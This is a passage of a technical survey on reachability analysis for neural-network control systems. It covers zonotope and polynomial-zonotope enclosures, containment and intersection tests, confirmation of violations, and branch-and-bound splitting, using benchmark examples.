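A polynomial zonotope combines the two ideas. It is a zonotope whose generators may also be multiplied by powers and products of the factors, so it can represent bent shapes such as the parabola of all points (α, α²). Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, use it for the network as well, replacing each neuron by a polynomial. In our example, a quadratic fits the ReLU better than a straight band:

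ReLU(z) = 0.5z + 0.5z² + 0.0625 + 0.0625·α_new.

The squared term is the same for both neurons because (−x)² = x², so it cancels in u. The next set runs from −0.5625 to 0.5625, compared with −0.75 to 0.75 for the ordinary zonotope.

Raising the degree of a Taylor polynomial doesn't always tighten the enclosure. Xie and Alanwar show that for some functions, the polynomial is accurate only within a short distance of its expansion point. For 1/(1 + 25x²) on the interval from −1 to 1, the Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times wider than the function's true range, and higher degrees make it wider still. They instead fit a Chebyshev polynomial to the whole interval, which gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. The same problem affects controllers that blend two modes through a sigmoid "gate", where a sharper gate narrows the sets that a Taylor polynomial can handle.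 Chebyshev polynomials help much less for functions such as the sine, which have no such limit on distance.

### Between the sampling instants

Suppose a cart is at position 0 with speed 1, and the controller applies an acceleration of −2 for one second. The cart's position at time t is t − t², which is 0 at the start and end of the second but 0.25 halfway through. If there is a wall at 0.2, the cart hits it, but checking only the two sampling instants would not reveal the collision.

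The tool therefore needs a second kind of set, which covers the whole interval between two instants. For linear plants, Wetzlinger and colleagues build it by computing the set at the end of the step, enclosing all straight lines from the states at the start to those at the end, and enlarging the result to allow for the curvature of the real paths. Under a constant acceleration a, a path departs from the straight line by at most |a|h²/8 during a step of length h. For the cart, this is 0.25, which is exactly the amount the endpoints missed. With ten steps of 0.1 seconds, the enlargement is only 0.0025 per step.

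Taylor models automatically cover the interval when time is a variable of the polynomial, as in the example above. But a method that uses a step-by-step model of the plant proves results only for the steps. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to a numerical approximation of the plant at the sampling instants. A claim about continuous motion would need two more enclosures, one for the approximation error and one for the times inside each step.

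### How the excess grows

Each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so any excess carries into later steps. In the two-neuron example, each step multiplies the box's half-width by 1.5. After five steps, the boxes reach 7.6, the zonotopes 0.24 and the true set 0.03. The boxes grow without limit even though the system converges to zero.

Besides lost dependence, such growth can come from wrapping, which happens when a tool encloses a set in a shape that doesn't fit it. If we rotate a square by 45 degrees and draw an upright square around it, the new square is about 1.41 times as wide. After eight such steps, the true square is back where it started, but the computed one is 16 times as wide. Smaller steps make this worse. After 360 rotations of one degree each, the computed square is about 480 times as wide as the true one. Short steps therefore reduce the enlargement for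 curvature but add more rounds of wrapping.

Zonotopes rotate exactly, so they avoid wrapping at first. However, every disturbance and every unstable neuron adds a generator each period, so a network with 100 unstable neurons would add 5,000 in 50 periods. Tools limit the number of generators by order reduction. The version that Wetzlinger and colleagues use replaces the generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis with a box around their sum. This brings back some wrapping, but only for the part of the set where it does little harm.

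For linear plants, one can also compute each set directly from the starting set instead of from the previous one, which avoids wrapping but takes more computation. A similar choice exists for closed loops with a network. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) contrasts "concrete" reachability, which computes a new box at every step, with "symbolic" reachability, which puts the equations for several steps into one optimisation problem and bounds only the final state. The symbolic version keeps the connections between steps, but the problem grows with each step it includes. The paper reduces the problem's size by working out which variables influence which and leaving out equations that don't matter for the bound.

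### Analysing controller and plant together

Manganaris and colleagues recount that the first closed-loop tools combined separate methods for networks and plants. *ReachNN* (2019) points out that passing on only an interval of actions loses information about how the action depends on the state. The box calculation above has the same error.

Even an exact set of actions can still lead to a reachable set that is too large if the tool stores the actions separately from the states. Tran, Cai and colleagues tested this on an emergency braking system for a car. One network chooses the braking force from the distance and the speed, and a second computes the acceleration from the force and the speed, so the analysis has to track which forces go with which speeds. Intervals and a method that computes each network's output set exactly as polyhedra both gave reachable sets too large to be useful after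 only two steps of 1/15 second. Star sets stayed tight for all 50 steps because states and actions share the same factors. A variant that needs less computation replaced the whole set with a box around it after every step, and its error was still almost zero for the first 45 steps. In this system, preserving the connection between state and action within a step mattered far more than preserving the connections between state variables from one step to the next.

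Converting between formats causes a similar loss. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, found that simply combining Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes for the network loses dependencies in every control cycle, until the result is useless. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, give the factors permanent labels to preserve linear dependencies from one component to the next.

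Analysing the controller and plant separately does have an advantage. Akinwande and colleagues note in *Closing the Loop* that it lets tools such as CROWN-Reach use fast methods made for networks, which CORA and POLAR can't use because they express everything in a plant-oriented format. Tools that express everything as an optimisation problem with binary variables also scale poorly to large networks. *Closing the Loop* encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between linear bounds, so that a CROWN-style calculation can run through controller and plant over many steps as if they were one network. Shen and Chou do something similar with Taylor models. A Taylor model with a linear polynomial is equivalent to two parallel linear bounds, so they require CROWN to give its upper and lower bounds equal slopes, and they pass the result to the plant calculation without reducing it to an interval.

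### Learned predictors

When a network predicts the next state, each round is one pass through it, so applying a ReLU predictor T times is the same as applying one network made of T copies in a row. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2020) uses this to compute an exact result for a learned model of a damped pendulum. The model has 12 neurons and predicts 0.1 seconds ahead, so 50 copies have 600 neurons. For starting angles between −90 and 90 degrees and angular velocities between −90 and 90 degrees per second, the combined network has 2,781 regions in which it is affine, out of 2⁶⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns. All starting states were inside the starting set after 50 steps. This result covers only step 50, so the pendulum model could leave the starting set in between.

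The analysis also revealed an error in the model. Only starting states with positive angles ended close to the resting position, although a real pendulum behaves the same on both sides.

Exact sets are impractical to compute for larger predictors. Shen and Chou tested a randomly initialised predictor with three layers of 96 neurons over 10 steps, from 128 starting sets. Bounding all steps jointly gave slightly tighter sets than bounding them one at a time, but their step-by-step version was about 100 times faster. They also trained predictors with a penalty on the size of the computed sets, which made the sets much tighter and the predictions only slightly less accurate. Training for accuracy alone does not tighten the sets, because an accurate network can still have many unstable neurons and large weights that inflate the bounds.

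A learned predictor can also replace a sensor in the analysis. When a controller steers by camera, no equation gives the image that belongs to a state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to generate the image from the state and feeds that image to the controller. It computes linear bounds on the action through both networks, then encloses the plant's next states in boxes. Earlier image generators also took random numbers as input, which the analysis had to bound loosely. Removing that input made the bounds on how well the system meets its requirement between 1.9 and 69 times narrower. The image network causes most of the remaining overestimate.

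### Networks defined by differential equations

In a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, the network gives the rate of change of the state instead of the next state:

dx/dt = g(x), where g is a network.

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) outputs its state after a fixed time. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, extend the NNV tool to these models, including ones that mix neural ODE layers with ordinary layers, and test it on classifiers and models of physical systems. The calculation is like that for a nonlinear plant, except that every small time step also requires bounds on a network.

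Long horizons are difficult here too. Shen and Chou extended their quadrotor tests to five times the original horizon, using a neural controller and continuous-time dynamics. The computed set became infinite in 42% of the runs. In the rest, its volume was typically 18.6 times that of a set estimated from many simulations. Splitting the sets reduced the share of infinite runs to 24% and the volume ratio to 6.2.

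Part of this difficulty is inherent in the problem. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies whether a trajectory of a neural ODE with five state variables and a piecewise linear g, computed in discrete steps, can enter a given region. With a limit on the number of steps, this question is NP-complete, so no known algorithm answers it efficiently in every case. Without a limit, no algorithm can answer it in every case. These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to check, as with the pendulum model and its 2,781 regions.

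## Testing the computed set against the requirement

A reachability run produces a list of sets, usually one for each time step and one for the interval that follows it. The tool must compare each set with the regions in the specification. The difficulty depends on the form of the set and of the region. Some comparisons take a few thousand multiplications, while others have no known efficient algorithm.

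### One half-space at a time

The simplest region is a half-space, the set of all x with d·x ≤ b, where d·x is a weighted sum of the state variables. A set lies inside it exactly when the largest value of d·x over the set is at most b. Viewed as a function of the direction d, this largest value is the set's support function. For a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁ to gₘ,

d·x = d·c + α₁(d·g₁) + … + αₘ(d·gₘ).

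Each factor can take any value between −1 and 1 independently of the others, so the maximum has every factor at whichever end makes its term positive:

ρ(d) = d·c + |d·g₁| + … + |d·gₘ|.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to keep a learning controller's actions within safe limits. Subtracting the absolute values instead of adding them gives the smallest value of d·x, and the zonotope misses the half-space exactly when this value is greater than b. With 10 state variables and 200 generators, the calculation takes about 2,000 multiplications and adds no error.

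In a star set, the factors have to satisfy shared inequalities, so we cannot choose them one by one. Bak and Tran find the extreme value with a linear program, which is also exact but takes more computation.

### Two related quantities

Comparing the range of distances with the range of required distances can fail to prove the cruise control rule even when it holds. Bounding the margin directly is more precise, and shared factors make it easy. Suppose that at some moment the computed set is

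distance = 55 + 4α₁ + α₂,
speed = 28 + 1.5α₁.

The two share α₁ because this controller drives faster when it has more room. The distance lies between 50 and 60 and the required distance between 47.1 and 51.3, so the ranges overlap. But the margin is

distance − 10 − 1.4 × speed = 5.8 + 1.9α₁ + α₂,

which is never below 2.9, so the rule holds.

The coarse comparison is sometimes enough. For the cruise control benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues plot the distance and the safe distance separately, and immrax counts the benchmark as verified because the two computed ranges never meet. When the ranges do meet, the tool should bound the margin before reporting an inconclusive result.

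The test also has to come before any operation that discards the relation between the distance and the required distance, such as drawing a box around the star sets, as Tran and colleagues do after each step. For a box, the smallest margin is the smallest distance minus the largest required distance, so testing the box is no better than comparing the two ranges.

Comparing the separate ranges of network outputs can also fail to prove a requirement that holds. If one class's score is always exactly 1 above another's, but both vary by 10 over the input set, their ranges overlap almost completely. A tool can instead bound the difference between the two scores directly by adding it to the network as a final layer, since the difference is linear in the outputs.

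### Inside a polytope or outside it

A polytope is a bounded region described by finitely many half-spaces, one for each face. A set lies inside the polytope exactly when it lies inside every half-space. The test therefore needs one support function evaluation per face, or eight for the four-dimensional box in the TORA benchmark.

Avoiding a polytope is a different problem. A set that lies entirely beyond one face misses the polytope, but a set can also miss it without lying beyond any single face. In the navigation benchmark, the obstacle is the square where both coordinates lie between 1 and 2. Suppose the computed positions form the line segment from (0.3, 1.5) to (1.5, 0.3). Each coordinate ranges from 0.3 to 1.5, which overlaps the range from 1 to 2, so none of the square's four faces separates the two sets. The segment still misses the square because it passes below the corner at (1,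 1).

A linear program settles the matter. The points of the segment are (0.9 + 0.6α, 0.9 − 0.6α), with α between −1 and 1, and a point in the obstacle would have to satisfy

0.9 + 0.6α ≥ 1 and 0.9 − 0.6α ≥ 1.

Adding the two inequalities gives 1.8 ≥ 2, which is impossible. The sum also gives a direction that separates the sets, since x + y is always 1.8 on the segment and at least 2 in the square. Whenever a bounded star set and a polytope don't meet, some weighted sum of their inequalities gives such a contradiction. A solver can return the weights, and a separate program can check them in exact arithmetic, which guards against rounding errors in the solver.

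In general, let the star set consist of all points c + Vα with Cα ≤ d, and let the unsafe polytope be the set of all x with Gx ≤ h. Substituting the first expression into the second inequality, as Bak and Tran do, gives the system

Cα ≤ d and GVα ≤ h − Gc.

One linear program decides whether a star set intersects an unsafe polytope, however many faces the polytope has, by checking whether any coefficients α satisfy the inequalities of both sets. A zonotope is a star set whose inequalities are −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1, so the same program works for it. A solution gives a point in both sets, but the system may be unable to reach that point if the star set is an over-approximation.

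### Several pieces, several regions

Splitting turns the computed set into a union of pieces. The union avoids an unsafe region if every piece does, and it lies in a safe region if every piece does. For one of the TORA controllers, JuliaReach splits the starting set into 240 boxes. With eight half-spaces to avoid, that makes 1,920 tests for each time interval. The tests are independent, so they are easy to run in parallel. An unsafe region made of several polytopes also only multiplies the number of tests.

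A safe region made of several polytopes, as in VerticalCAS, is harder to check. Suppose a piece of the computed set covers the interval from 0 to 2 and the safe polytopes are 0 to 1.2 and 0.8 to 2, so neither contains the whole piece. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019) gives an exact test, using binary variables, for whether a set lies inside at least one of several polytopes. This condition is stricter than lying inside their union, and the interval fails it even though the union covers it. Cutting the interval at 1 solves the problem because each half then fits inside one polytope.

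The alternative is to describe the unsafe states. A state is outside every safe polytope if it violates at least one face of each, so each way of picking one face from every polytope gives a piece of the unsafe region. Five boxes with eight faces each give up to 8⁵ = 32,768 pieces. Many may be empty, but the tool has to compute which ones are.

### Sets from different times

The sets of all time steps can be merged into one and tested together if the system must avoid the same region throughout the run, as long as the tool keeps the union as separate pieces and doesn't enclose it in a larger shape. This approach can fail when the requirement changes with time.

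In the single pendulum benchmark, the limit on the angle applies only from 0.5 seconds on, and nearly all starting angles exceed it. Any set that covers the whole run contains those angles, so it fails the test even if every trajectory meets the requirement. The tool should test only the sets from 0.5 seconds on.

Moving obstacles raise the same problem. Suppose a robot crosses a railway track between 2 and 3 seconds, and a train passes between 5 and 6 seconds. Merged over time, the set of robot positions overlaps the set of train positions, although the robot and train are never at the same place at the same time.

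A computed set can also straddle the start of the time window. If the window starts at 0.5 seconds and one set covers 0.48 to 0.52 seconds, testing the whole set requires the angle to be safe 0.02 seconds too early. A proof would still be valid, but the test is stricter than the requirement. Ending a time step at exactly 0.5 seconds avoids this. A similar refinement helps JuliaReach with the 500-neuron car, which reaches its goal only at the end of the allowed 10 seconds. The tool evaluates its Taylor model at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the whole last interval, which gives a smaller set to compare with the goal.

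### Is one zonotope inside another?

Sometimes the target region is itself a zonotope instead of a region described by a list of faces. For example, if the system's rules don't change with time and all states return to the starting set at the end of a control period, the sets computed up to then also contain the states at every later time. To prove that the states return, the tool has to show that the zonotope computed for the end of the period lies inside the starting zonotope.

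The outer zonotope may have far too many faces to test one by one. A zonotope with m generators in n dimensions can have twice as many faces as there are ways to choose n − 1 of the generators. With 20 generators in 10 dimensions, this is 335,920 faces.

Walter and colleagues note that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete. If the inner zonotope is not contained, a single point of it outside the outer zonotope is enough to prove this, and a linear program can check that point quickly. But no known algorithm efficiently finds such a point, or rules one out, in every case.

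Tools therefore use a sufficient condition from Sadraddini and Tedrake. Let the inner zonotope have centre c and generators gⱼ, and the outer one centre e and generators hᵢ. The test tries to write everything in terms of the outer generators:

gⱼ = Σᵢ Γᵢⱼhᵢ for every j, and e − c = Σᵢ βᵢhᵢ.

An inner point c + Σⱼ αⱼgⱼ is then equal to

e + Σᵢ (Σⱼ Γᵢⱼαⱼ − βᵢ)hᵢ.

It lies in the outer zonotope if every bracket is between −1 and 1, and this holds for all inner points if

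|βᵢ| + Σⱼ |Γᵢⱼ| ≤ 1 for every i.

A linear program can search for suitable numbers Γᵢⱼ and βᵢ. For example, suppose both centres are zero, the outer generators are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the inner generators are (1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5). The inner generator (1, 1) is also an outer generator, and (0.5, −0.5) is half of (1, 0) minus half of (0, 1). The sums for the three outer generators are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which proves containment.

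The test can fail even when the inner zonotope is contained in the outer one. It requires a single linear rule that gives the outer factors for every inner point, whereas containment only requires that the factors can be chosen separately for each point. Sadraddini and Tedrake give a three-dimensional example in which the test succeeds only after they shrink the inner zonotope to 99.15% of its size.

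They also measured this loss on more than 10,000 random cases in 3 to 10 dimensions, with at most 12 generators. It was below 1% in nearly 98% of the cases and never above 10%, but it tended to grow with the dimension. The loss can be much larger for other shapes. Their analogous test for sums of two polytopes could not prove that the sum of a triangle and a thin rectangle is contained in itself. It succeeded only after they shrank the inner copy to 68%.

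Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, prove how bad the zonotope test can get. Let r be the smallest factor by which we must scale the outer zonotope about its centre to make it contain the inner one. The inner zonotope is contained exactly when r ≤ 1. The linear program can be rephrased to compute an estimate of r that is never too small, and they show that

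r ≤ estimate ≤ √m · r,

where m is the number of inner generators, plus one if the centres differ. An estimate of at most 1 therefore proves containment, and an estimate above √m disproves it. With m = 25, values between 1 and 5 leave the question open. If the outer zonotope is a parallelotope, meaning that it has exactly n linearly independent generators, the estimate is exact.

They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within any constant factor of r, unless every problem in the class NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt. This is consistent with the √m bound, because √m grows with the number of generators. Computing r to arbitrary precision is hard even when the outer zonotope has fewer than two generators per dimension, so keeping that zonotope simple doesn't remove the difficulty.

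The test is quick enough to use inside a larger optimisation. Kulmburg and colleagues used it to compute safe sets for lines of up to ten vehicles (20 state variables). For four vehicles, the computation took 19 seconds, compared with about six hours for an earlier method that instead steers all states into a fixed target set.

### Polynomial zonotopes

The precision of polynomial zonotopes makes them harder to test against the requirement. *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proves that deciding whether a polynomial zonotope intersects even a single half-space is NP-hard.

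The proof starts from a known hard problem, which is to divide the points of a graph into two groups and delete as few edges as possible, leaving only edges between the groups. Each point i has a factor αᵢ, equal to 1 in one group and −1 in the other. In the sum of ½αᵢαⱼ over all edges, an edge between the groups contributes −½ and an edge within a group contributes +½. Adding half the number of edges to this sum gives the number of edges to delete. In a triangle, the best division puts two points in one group and one in the other, so the sum is −½. Adding 3/2 gives 1, which counts the edge between the two points in the same group.

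The factors of a polynomial zonotope can also take values between −1 and 1, but the sum still has a minimum where every factor is −1 or 1, because it is linear in each factor when the others are fixed. A fast test for half-spaces would therefore solve the graph problem quickly. The proof uses only products of two different factors, which are about the simplest polynomials that an ordinary zonotope cannot represent.

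The standard method works around this in steps:

1. Enclose the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary zonotope, by replacing each product of factors with a new, independent factor. If a product has only even powers, it lies between 0 and 1, and the replacement takes this into account.
2. If the ordinary zonotope misses the unsafe region, stop, because the original set misses it too.
3. Otherwise, pick a point of the polynomial zonotope. If it lies in the unsafe region, stop, because the sets do intersect.
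4. Otherwise, cut the range of one factor in half and repeat the procedure for both pieces.

Huang and colleagues give an example in two dimensions. The set consists of all points

(4, 4) + β₁(1, 0) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 2) + α₁³α₂(2, 2),

and the unsafe region is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Adding the two coordinates gives

x₁ + x₂ = 8 + β₁ + 2α₁ + 3α₂ + 4α₁³α₂.

The minimum is 2, at β₁ = −1, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = −1, so the set misses the unsafe region. The ordinary zonotope replaces α₁³α₂ with an independent factor. All four factors can then equal −1 at once, which gives 8 − 1 − 2 − 3 − 4 = −2. This intersection is spurious because, in the real set, α₁ = α₂ = −1 makes α₁³α₂ equal to +1.

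To split α₁, we replace it by (1 + α₁)/2 in one piece and by −(1 + α₁)/2 in the other, where the new α₁ again runs from −1 to 1. Expanding the cube and collecting equal terms gives, for the positive half,

9 + β₁ + α₁ + 3.5α₂ + 1.5α₁α₂ + 1.5α₁²α₂ + 0.5α₁³α₂.

The coefficients after the 9 add up to 9, so the new zonotope's minimum is 0, which still touches the unsafe region. The same calculation for the other pieces gives:

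| Piece | True minimum of x₁ + x₂ | Minimum over the zonotope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No split | 2 | −2 |
| α₁ from 0 to 1 | 2 | 0 |
| α₁ from −1 to 0 | 3.46 | −1 |
| α₂ from 0 to 1 | 4 | 1 |
| α₂ from −1 to 0 | 2 | −2 |

Splitting α₁ raises the zonotope minimum of both halves, but the spurious intersection remains in each. Splitting α₂ removes it from the positive half but leaves the minimum of the negative half at −2, the same as before the split. Splitting both factors gives four pieces with minima of 4.25, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.25, which removes the spurious intersection entirely.

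Splitting can even make the enclosure looser. For α between −1 and 1, the values of α² fill the interval from 0 to 1, and the zonotope matches this interval exactly because the power is even. After a split, both halves have the form (1 + 2α + α²)/4. In the zonotope, α and α² vary independently, so α = −1 can occur with α² = 0, and the range grows to −0.25 to 1. A test that the set avoids the region x ≤ −0.1 would succeed before the split and fail after it.

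The error of the first step also has no general limit. Huang and colleagues show this with Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between −1 and 1 when α does. The zonotope runs from −7 to 7 for 4α³ − 3α and from −41 to 41 for 16α⁵ − 20α³ + 5α, and it widens without limit as the degree increases.

The method still converges if it keeps splitting every factor in turn. Huang and colleagues bound the error by the total size of the generators that belong to products and powers. Each full round of splits multiplies this bound by at most 1 − (½)ᵏ, where k is the highest total degree. In the example k is 4, so the guaranteed improvement is only about 6% per round, although the actual improvement was much larger.

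The number of pieces is the bigger obstacle. One round over r factors makes 2ʳ pieces. Huang and colleagues tried to plot a reachable set with around 50 such factors, for which a full round would need about 10¹⁵ pieces. After more than an hour, the plotted enclosure was still far from the true boundary. A tool can thus have a precise description of a safe set and still be unable to show that the set is safe. If every factor appears only to the first power, one can instead evaluate the expression at all the corners, as Huang and colleagues did to find the true boundary in their plot, but the number of corners also doubles with each factor.

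### Requirements with curved boundaries

The tests above require regions with flat faces. The spacecraft docking rule limits the speed to 0.2 + 0.002054 times the distance from the target, and the region it defines has no flat faces. The tool therefore has to test a stricter rule whose region has flat faces. Such a replacement may only shrink a safe region or enlarge an unsafe one.

For a given limit L, the allowed velocities form a disc of radius L. A polygon with its corners on the circle lies inside the disc, so any velocity in the polygon obeys the limit. If it is a regular polygon with k sides and uⱼ is the direction perpendicular to side j, the polygon is described by

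uⱼ·v ≤ cos(π/k)·L for j = 1 to k.

L itself depends on the distance, which we replace by something smaller and linear. For any direction w of length 1, the distance is at least w·s, where s is the position. Each condition then becomes

uⱼ·v ≤ cos(π/k)·(0.2 + 0.002054·w·s),

which is a half-space in the four state variables. One support function tests it and preserves the relation between speed and position.

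The stricter rule that bounds v_x and v_y separately is the case k = 4, with w pointing along the diagonal. It excludes up to 29% of the allowed speed, depending on direction. Eight sides reduce this loss to at most 7.6%, and 32 sides to at most 0.5%. An eight-sided rule with corners on the axes and diagonals accepts a craft at (70, 70) moving along one axis at speed 0.3, but the four-sided rule rejects it.

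The bound on the distance also depends on the direction w. With w along the diagonal, the bound is exact at (70, 70), but at (70, 106) it gives 124.5 instead of 127.0, which lowers the speed limit by about 0.005. Losses of this size can matter, because the fastest starting velocity at the nearest position leaves a margin of only 0.007. Pointing w at the centre of each computed set keeps them small.

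Bak and Tran faced the reverse problem with their aircraft. A range of speeds and a range of headings together describe a piece of a ring in the plane of velocities, and the approximation had to contain the whole piece because their analysis had to cover every state in it. They used a polygon with five corners: two at the lowest speed, two at the highest, and one where the tangents to the outer circle at the two highest-speed corners meet. The fifth corner exceeds the highest speed by only 0.4% for a heading range of 10 degrees, but by 3.5% for 30 degrees, so dividing the headings into smaller ranges makes the polygon fit more tightly.

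Another option is to keep the speed rule curved. If we replace only the distance by w·s, and the resulting speed limit is positive, we can square both sides to get

v_x² + v_y² − (0.2 + 0.002054·w·s)² ≤ 0.

For a polynomial zonotope, the left-hand side is again a polynomial in the factors. Using this polynomial avoids the polygon's error, but maximizing it is the kind of problem that Huang and colleagues proved hard.

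A better test may not be enough to solve the docking benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", and no test can prove the rule from a set that is too large. JuliaReach proves the rule when each velocity component starts within 0.14 of zero instead of 0.28. The highest starting speed is then 0.198, which the rule allows at any distance.

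## Safe, unsafe or undecided: what each result proves

Comparing a computed set with the specification can have three results, and only two of them settle the question:

| Result of the comparison | Requirement: never enter the unsafe set | Requirement: be in the goal set at time T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | The over-approximation misses the unsafe set at all times | The over-approximation at T lies inside the goal |
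| Violation | The under-approximation meets the unsafe set at some time | The under-approximation at T sticks out of the goal |
| Undecided | The over-approximation meets the unsafe set, but the under-approximation does not | The over-approximation at T sticks out of the goal, but the under-approximation does not |

The true reachable set contains every state in the under-approximation and lies inside the over-approximation, so it cannot intersect a set that the over-approximation does not. For a requirement to stay in a safe set, the right-hand column applies at every moment instead of only at T.

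The toy cart with the wall at −1 shows why the last row proves nothing. Its crude over-approximation touches the wall at step 2, when the cart is nowhere near it, and at step 13, when the cart can collide with it, and the comparison looks the same both times. An under-approximation that misses the unsafe set also proves nothing. For example, if we leave out the disturbance, the cart settles towards zero and never comes near the wall, even though it can collide when the disturbance is included.

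An over-approximation can prove a violation only when it lies entirely inside the unsafe set at some moment. The true reachable set is never empty, so at least one trajectory is then in the unsafe set. This rarely happens with a large starting set, but tools use this test to confirm a single violating run.

Reaching a goal by a deadline is harder to disprove, because a violation is a trajectory that stays outside the goal at every step. If the over-approximation lies entirely outside the goal at every step, all trajectories fail. But an under-approximation that lies partly outside the goal at every step does not prove a violation, since different trajectories may be outside at different times. The same is true of exact reachable sets. The cart that moves exactly 1 per step always visits its goal, although its reachable set is never entirely inside the goal.

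For the requirements in the table, an exact reachable set always either proves the requirement or shows a violation. If it also records which starting states lead to which reachable states, it can decide whether deadlines are met. Vincent and Schwager compute exact sets for ReLU networks one cell at a time, where a cell is a region of inputs on which the network is affine. Their algorithm can stop at the first cell with an unsafe output. On ACAS Xu, it found unsafe inputs many times faster than the fastest earlier exact method, which had to compute the whole set first. Proving that no unsafe input exists took about twice as long as with the earlier method, because the algorithm has to visit every cell.

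### Confirming a violation

When the result is undecided, a quick first step is to look for a real violation, starting from the states that could produce the overlap with the unsafe region. In the two-neuron example, a state x between −1 and 1 moves to x − 0.5u and must stay between −1.2 and 1.2. The box calculation gives a highest next state of 1.5, which could only come from x = 1, but a run from there ends at 0.5. This candidate is therefore spurious, although the run does not rule out violations from other starting states.

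A simulated run that enters the unsafe set doesn't prove that the model is unsafe, because simulating a continuous plant introduces numerical errors. Euler's method, the simplest, moves the state in a straight line during each step. For example, a weight on a spring with acceleration −x, starting at rest at x = 1, swings between −1 and 1 forever. Euler's method with steps of 0.1 seconds puts it at 1.37 after one full swing. If the unsafe set began at 1.2, the simulation would show a violation that doesn't occur in the model.

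The result for the single pendulum benchmark depends on whether the model uses continuous or discrete time. According to Sasaki and colleagues, three tools prove that the continuous pendulum meets its requirement. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues replace the pendulum's equations with Euler steps of 0.05 seconds, and the requirement then fails. This is a genuine violation if the discrete-time model is itself the system being checked, but it would be a false alarm if the steps were meant to simulate the continuous pendulum.

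To rule out such errors, the tool reruns the reachability analysis with only the suspicious state as the starting set, which produces a thin tube that contains the true run. If the whole tube is inside the unsafe set at some moment, the true run is too, and the violation is certain. If the tube only overlaps the boundary, the tool can try again with smaller steps or higher-degree polynomials. When the model has disturbances, the tool also has to fix one allowed disturbance signal.

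Enclosing one run takes much less work than enclosing all of them. For a single input, every ReLU neuron is either on or off, except in the rare case where the neuron's input is exactly zero. The network's first action is therefore exact up to rounding, and the tube usually stays thin enough that few neurons are unstable at later steps.

CORA and JuliaReach can both prove a violation from a single run. CORA first simulates random runs. If a run violates the specification, CORA encloses it in a validated set; otherwise, it tries to prove safety. JuliaReach found a violation for one of the two double pendulum controllers by starting every variable at its highest allowed value. The pendulum left its safe set within 18 control periods of 0.02 seconds. The validated analysis took 0.4 seconds, while proving the other controller safe took 14 minutes. In the airplane benchmark, which JuliaReach also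 started from the highest values, the sideways position leaves its safe range within 0.7 seconds.

CROWN-Reach reports violations from plain simulation. For the double pendulum, it used the same starting state as JuliaReach, so JuliaReach's tube confirms the violation. The VerticalCAS model moves in discrete steps, so rounding is the only numerical error in a simulation.

### Splitting the starting set

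If no violation turns up, the tool can try to tighten the over-approximation. Splitting the starting set is the most common way. In the two-neuron example, we cut it at zero and repeat the box calculation for each half:

- For x from 0 to 1, the second neuron is off. The action lies between 0 and 1, so the next state lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.
- For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron is off. The action lies between −1 and 0, so the next state lies between −1 and 0.5.

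Both results lie inside the safe set from −1.2 to 1.2. Splitting the starting set once was therefore enough for the box calculation to prove safety, which it could not do for the whole set at once.

The result depends on where we cut. If we cut at 0.5 instead, both neurons are still unstable on the piece from −1 to 0.5. The action there lies between −1 and 0.5, and the lowest next state is −1 − 0.25 = −1.25, which is outside the safe set.

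Smaller pieces keep improving the result. If we cut each half into equal pieces of width w, the computed next set runs from −(0.5 + 0.5w) to 0.5 + 0.5w:

| Number of pieces | Width of each piece | Computed next set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.25 | −0.625 to 0.625 |

The true set runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so halving the width of each piece halves the amount by which the computed set exceeds it. Halving every width doubles the number of pieces when there is one state variable and multiplies it by 64 when there are six.

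The number of pieces grows quickly in the benchmarks. For the safe double pendulum controller, JuliaReach needed 72 pieces and CROWN-Reach 225, while CORA's result was "unknown". For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor's requirement from the full starting set, where six variables each range from −0.4 to 0.4, but it succeeded when each ranged from −0.004 to 0.004. Covering the full set with boxes of that size would take 100⁶ pieces, or a trillion. Larger boxes would probably be enough in many places, so it is more efficient to split only where the proof fails.

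### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound does this automatically. It keeps a list of open pieces, which at first contains only the whole problem, and repeats the following steps:

1. Take a piece from the list and compute bounds for it.
2. If the bounds prove the requirement, discard the piece.
3. Otherwise look for a counterexample in it, and stop if there is one.
4. Otherwise split the piece in two and put both parts back on the list.

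If the list becomes empty, the requirement holds. Suppose the safe set in our example were −0.7 to 0.7. If we kept halving every piece, we would need eight pieces of width 0.25. Branch-and-bound needs only six, because the pieces from −0.5 to 0 and from 0 to 0.5 already pass and are not halved again.

It can also split a neuron, which divides the inputs into those for which the neuron is on and those for which it is off. In our example, this is the same as cutting the starting set at zero. For a neuron deeper in the network, the two parts can have complicated shapes, and a method that bounds each neuron separately can't make full use of the condition z ≥ 0 on that neuron's input.

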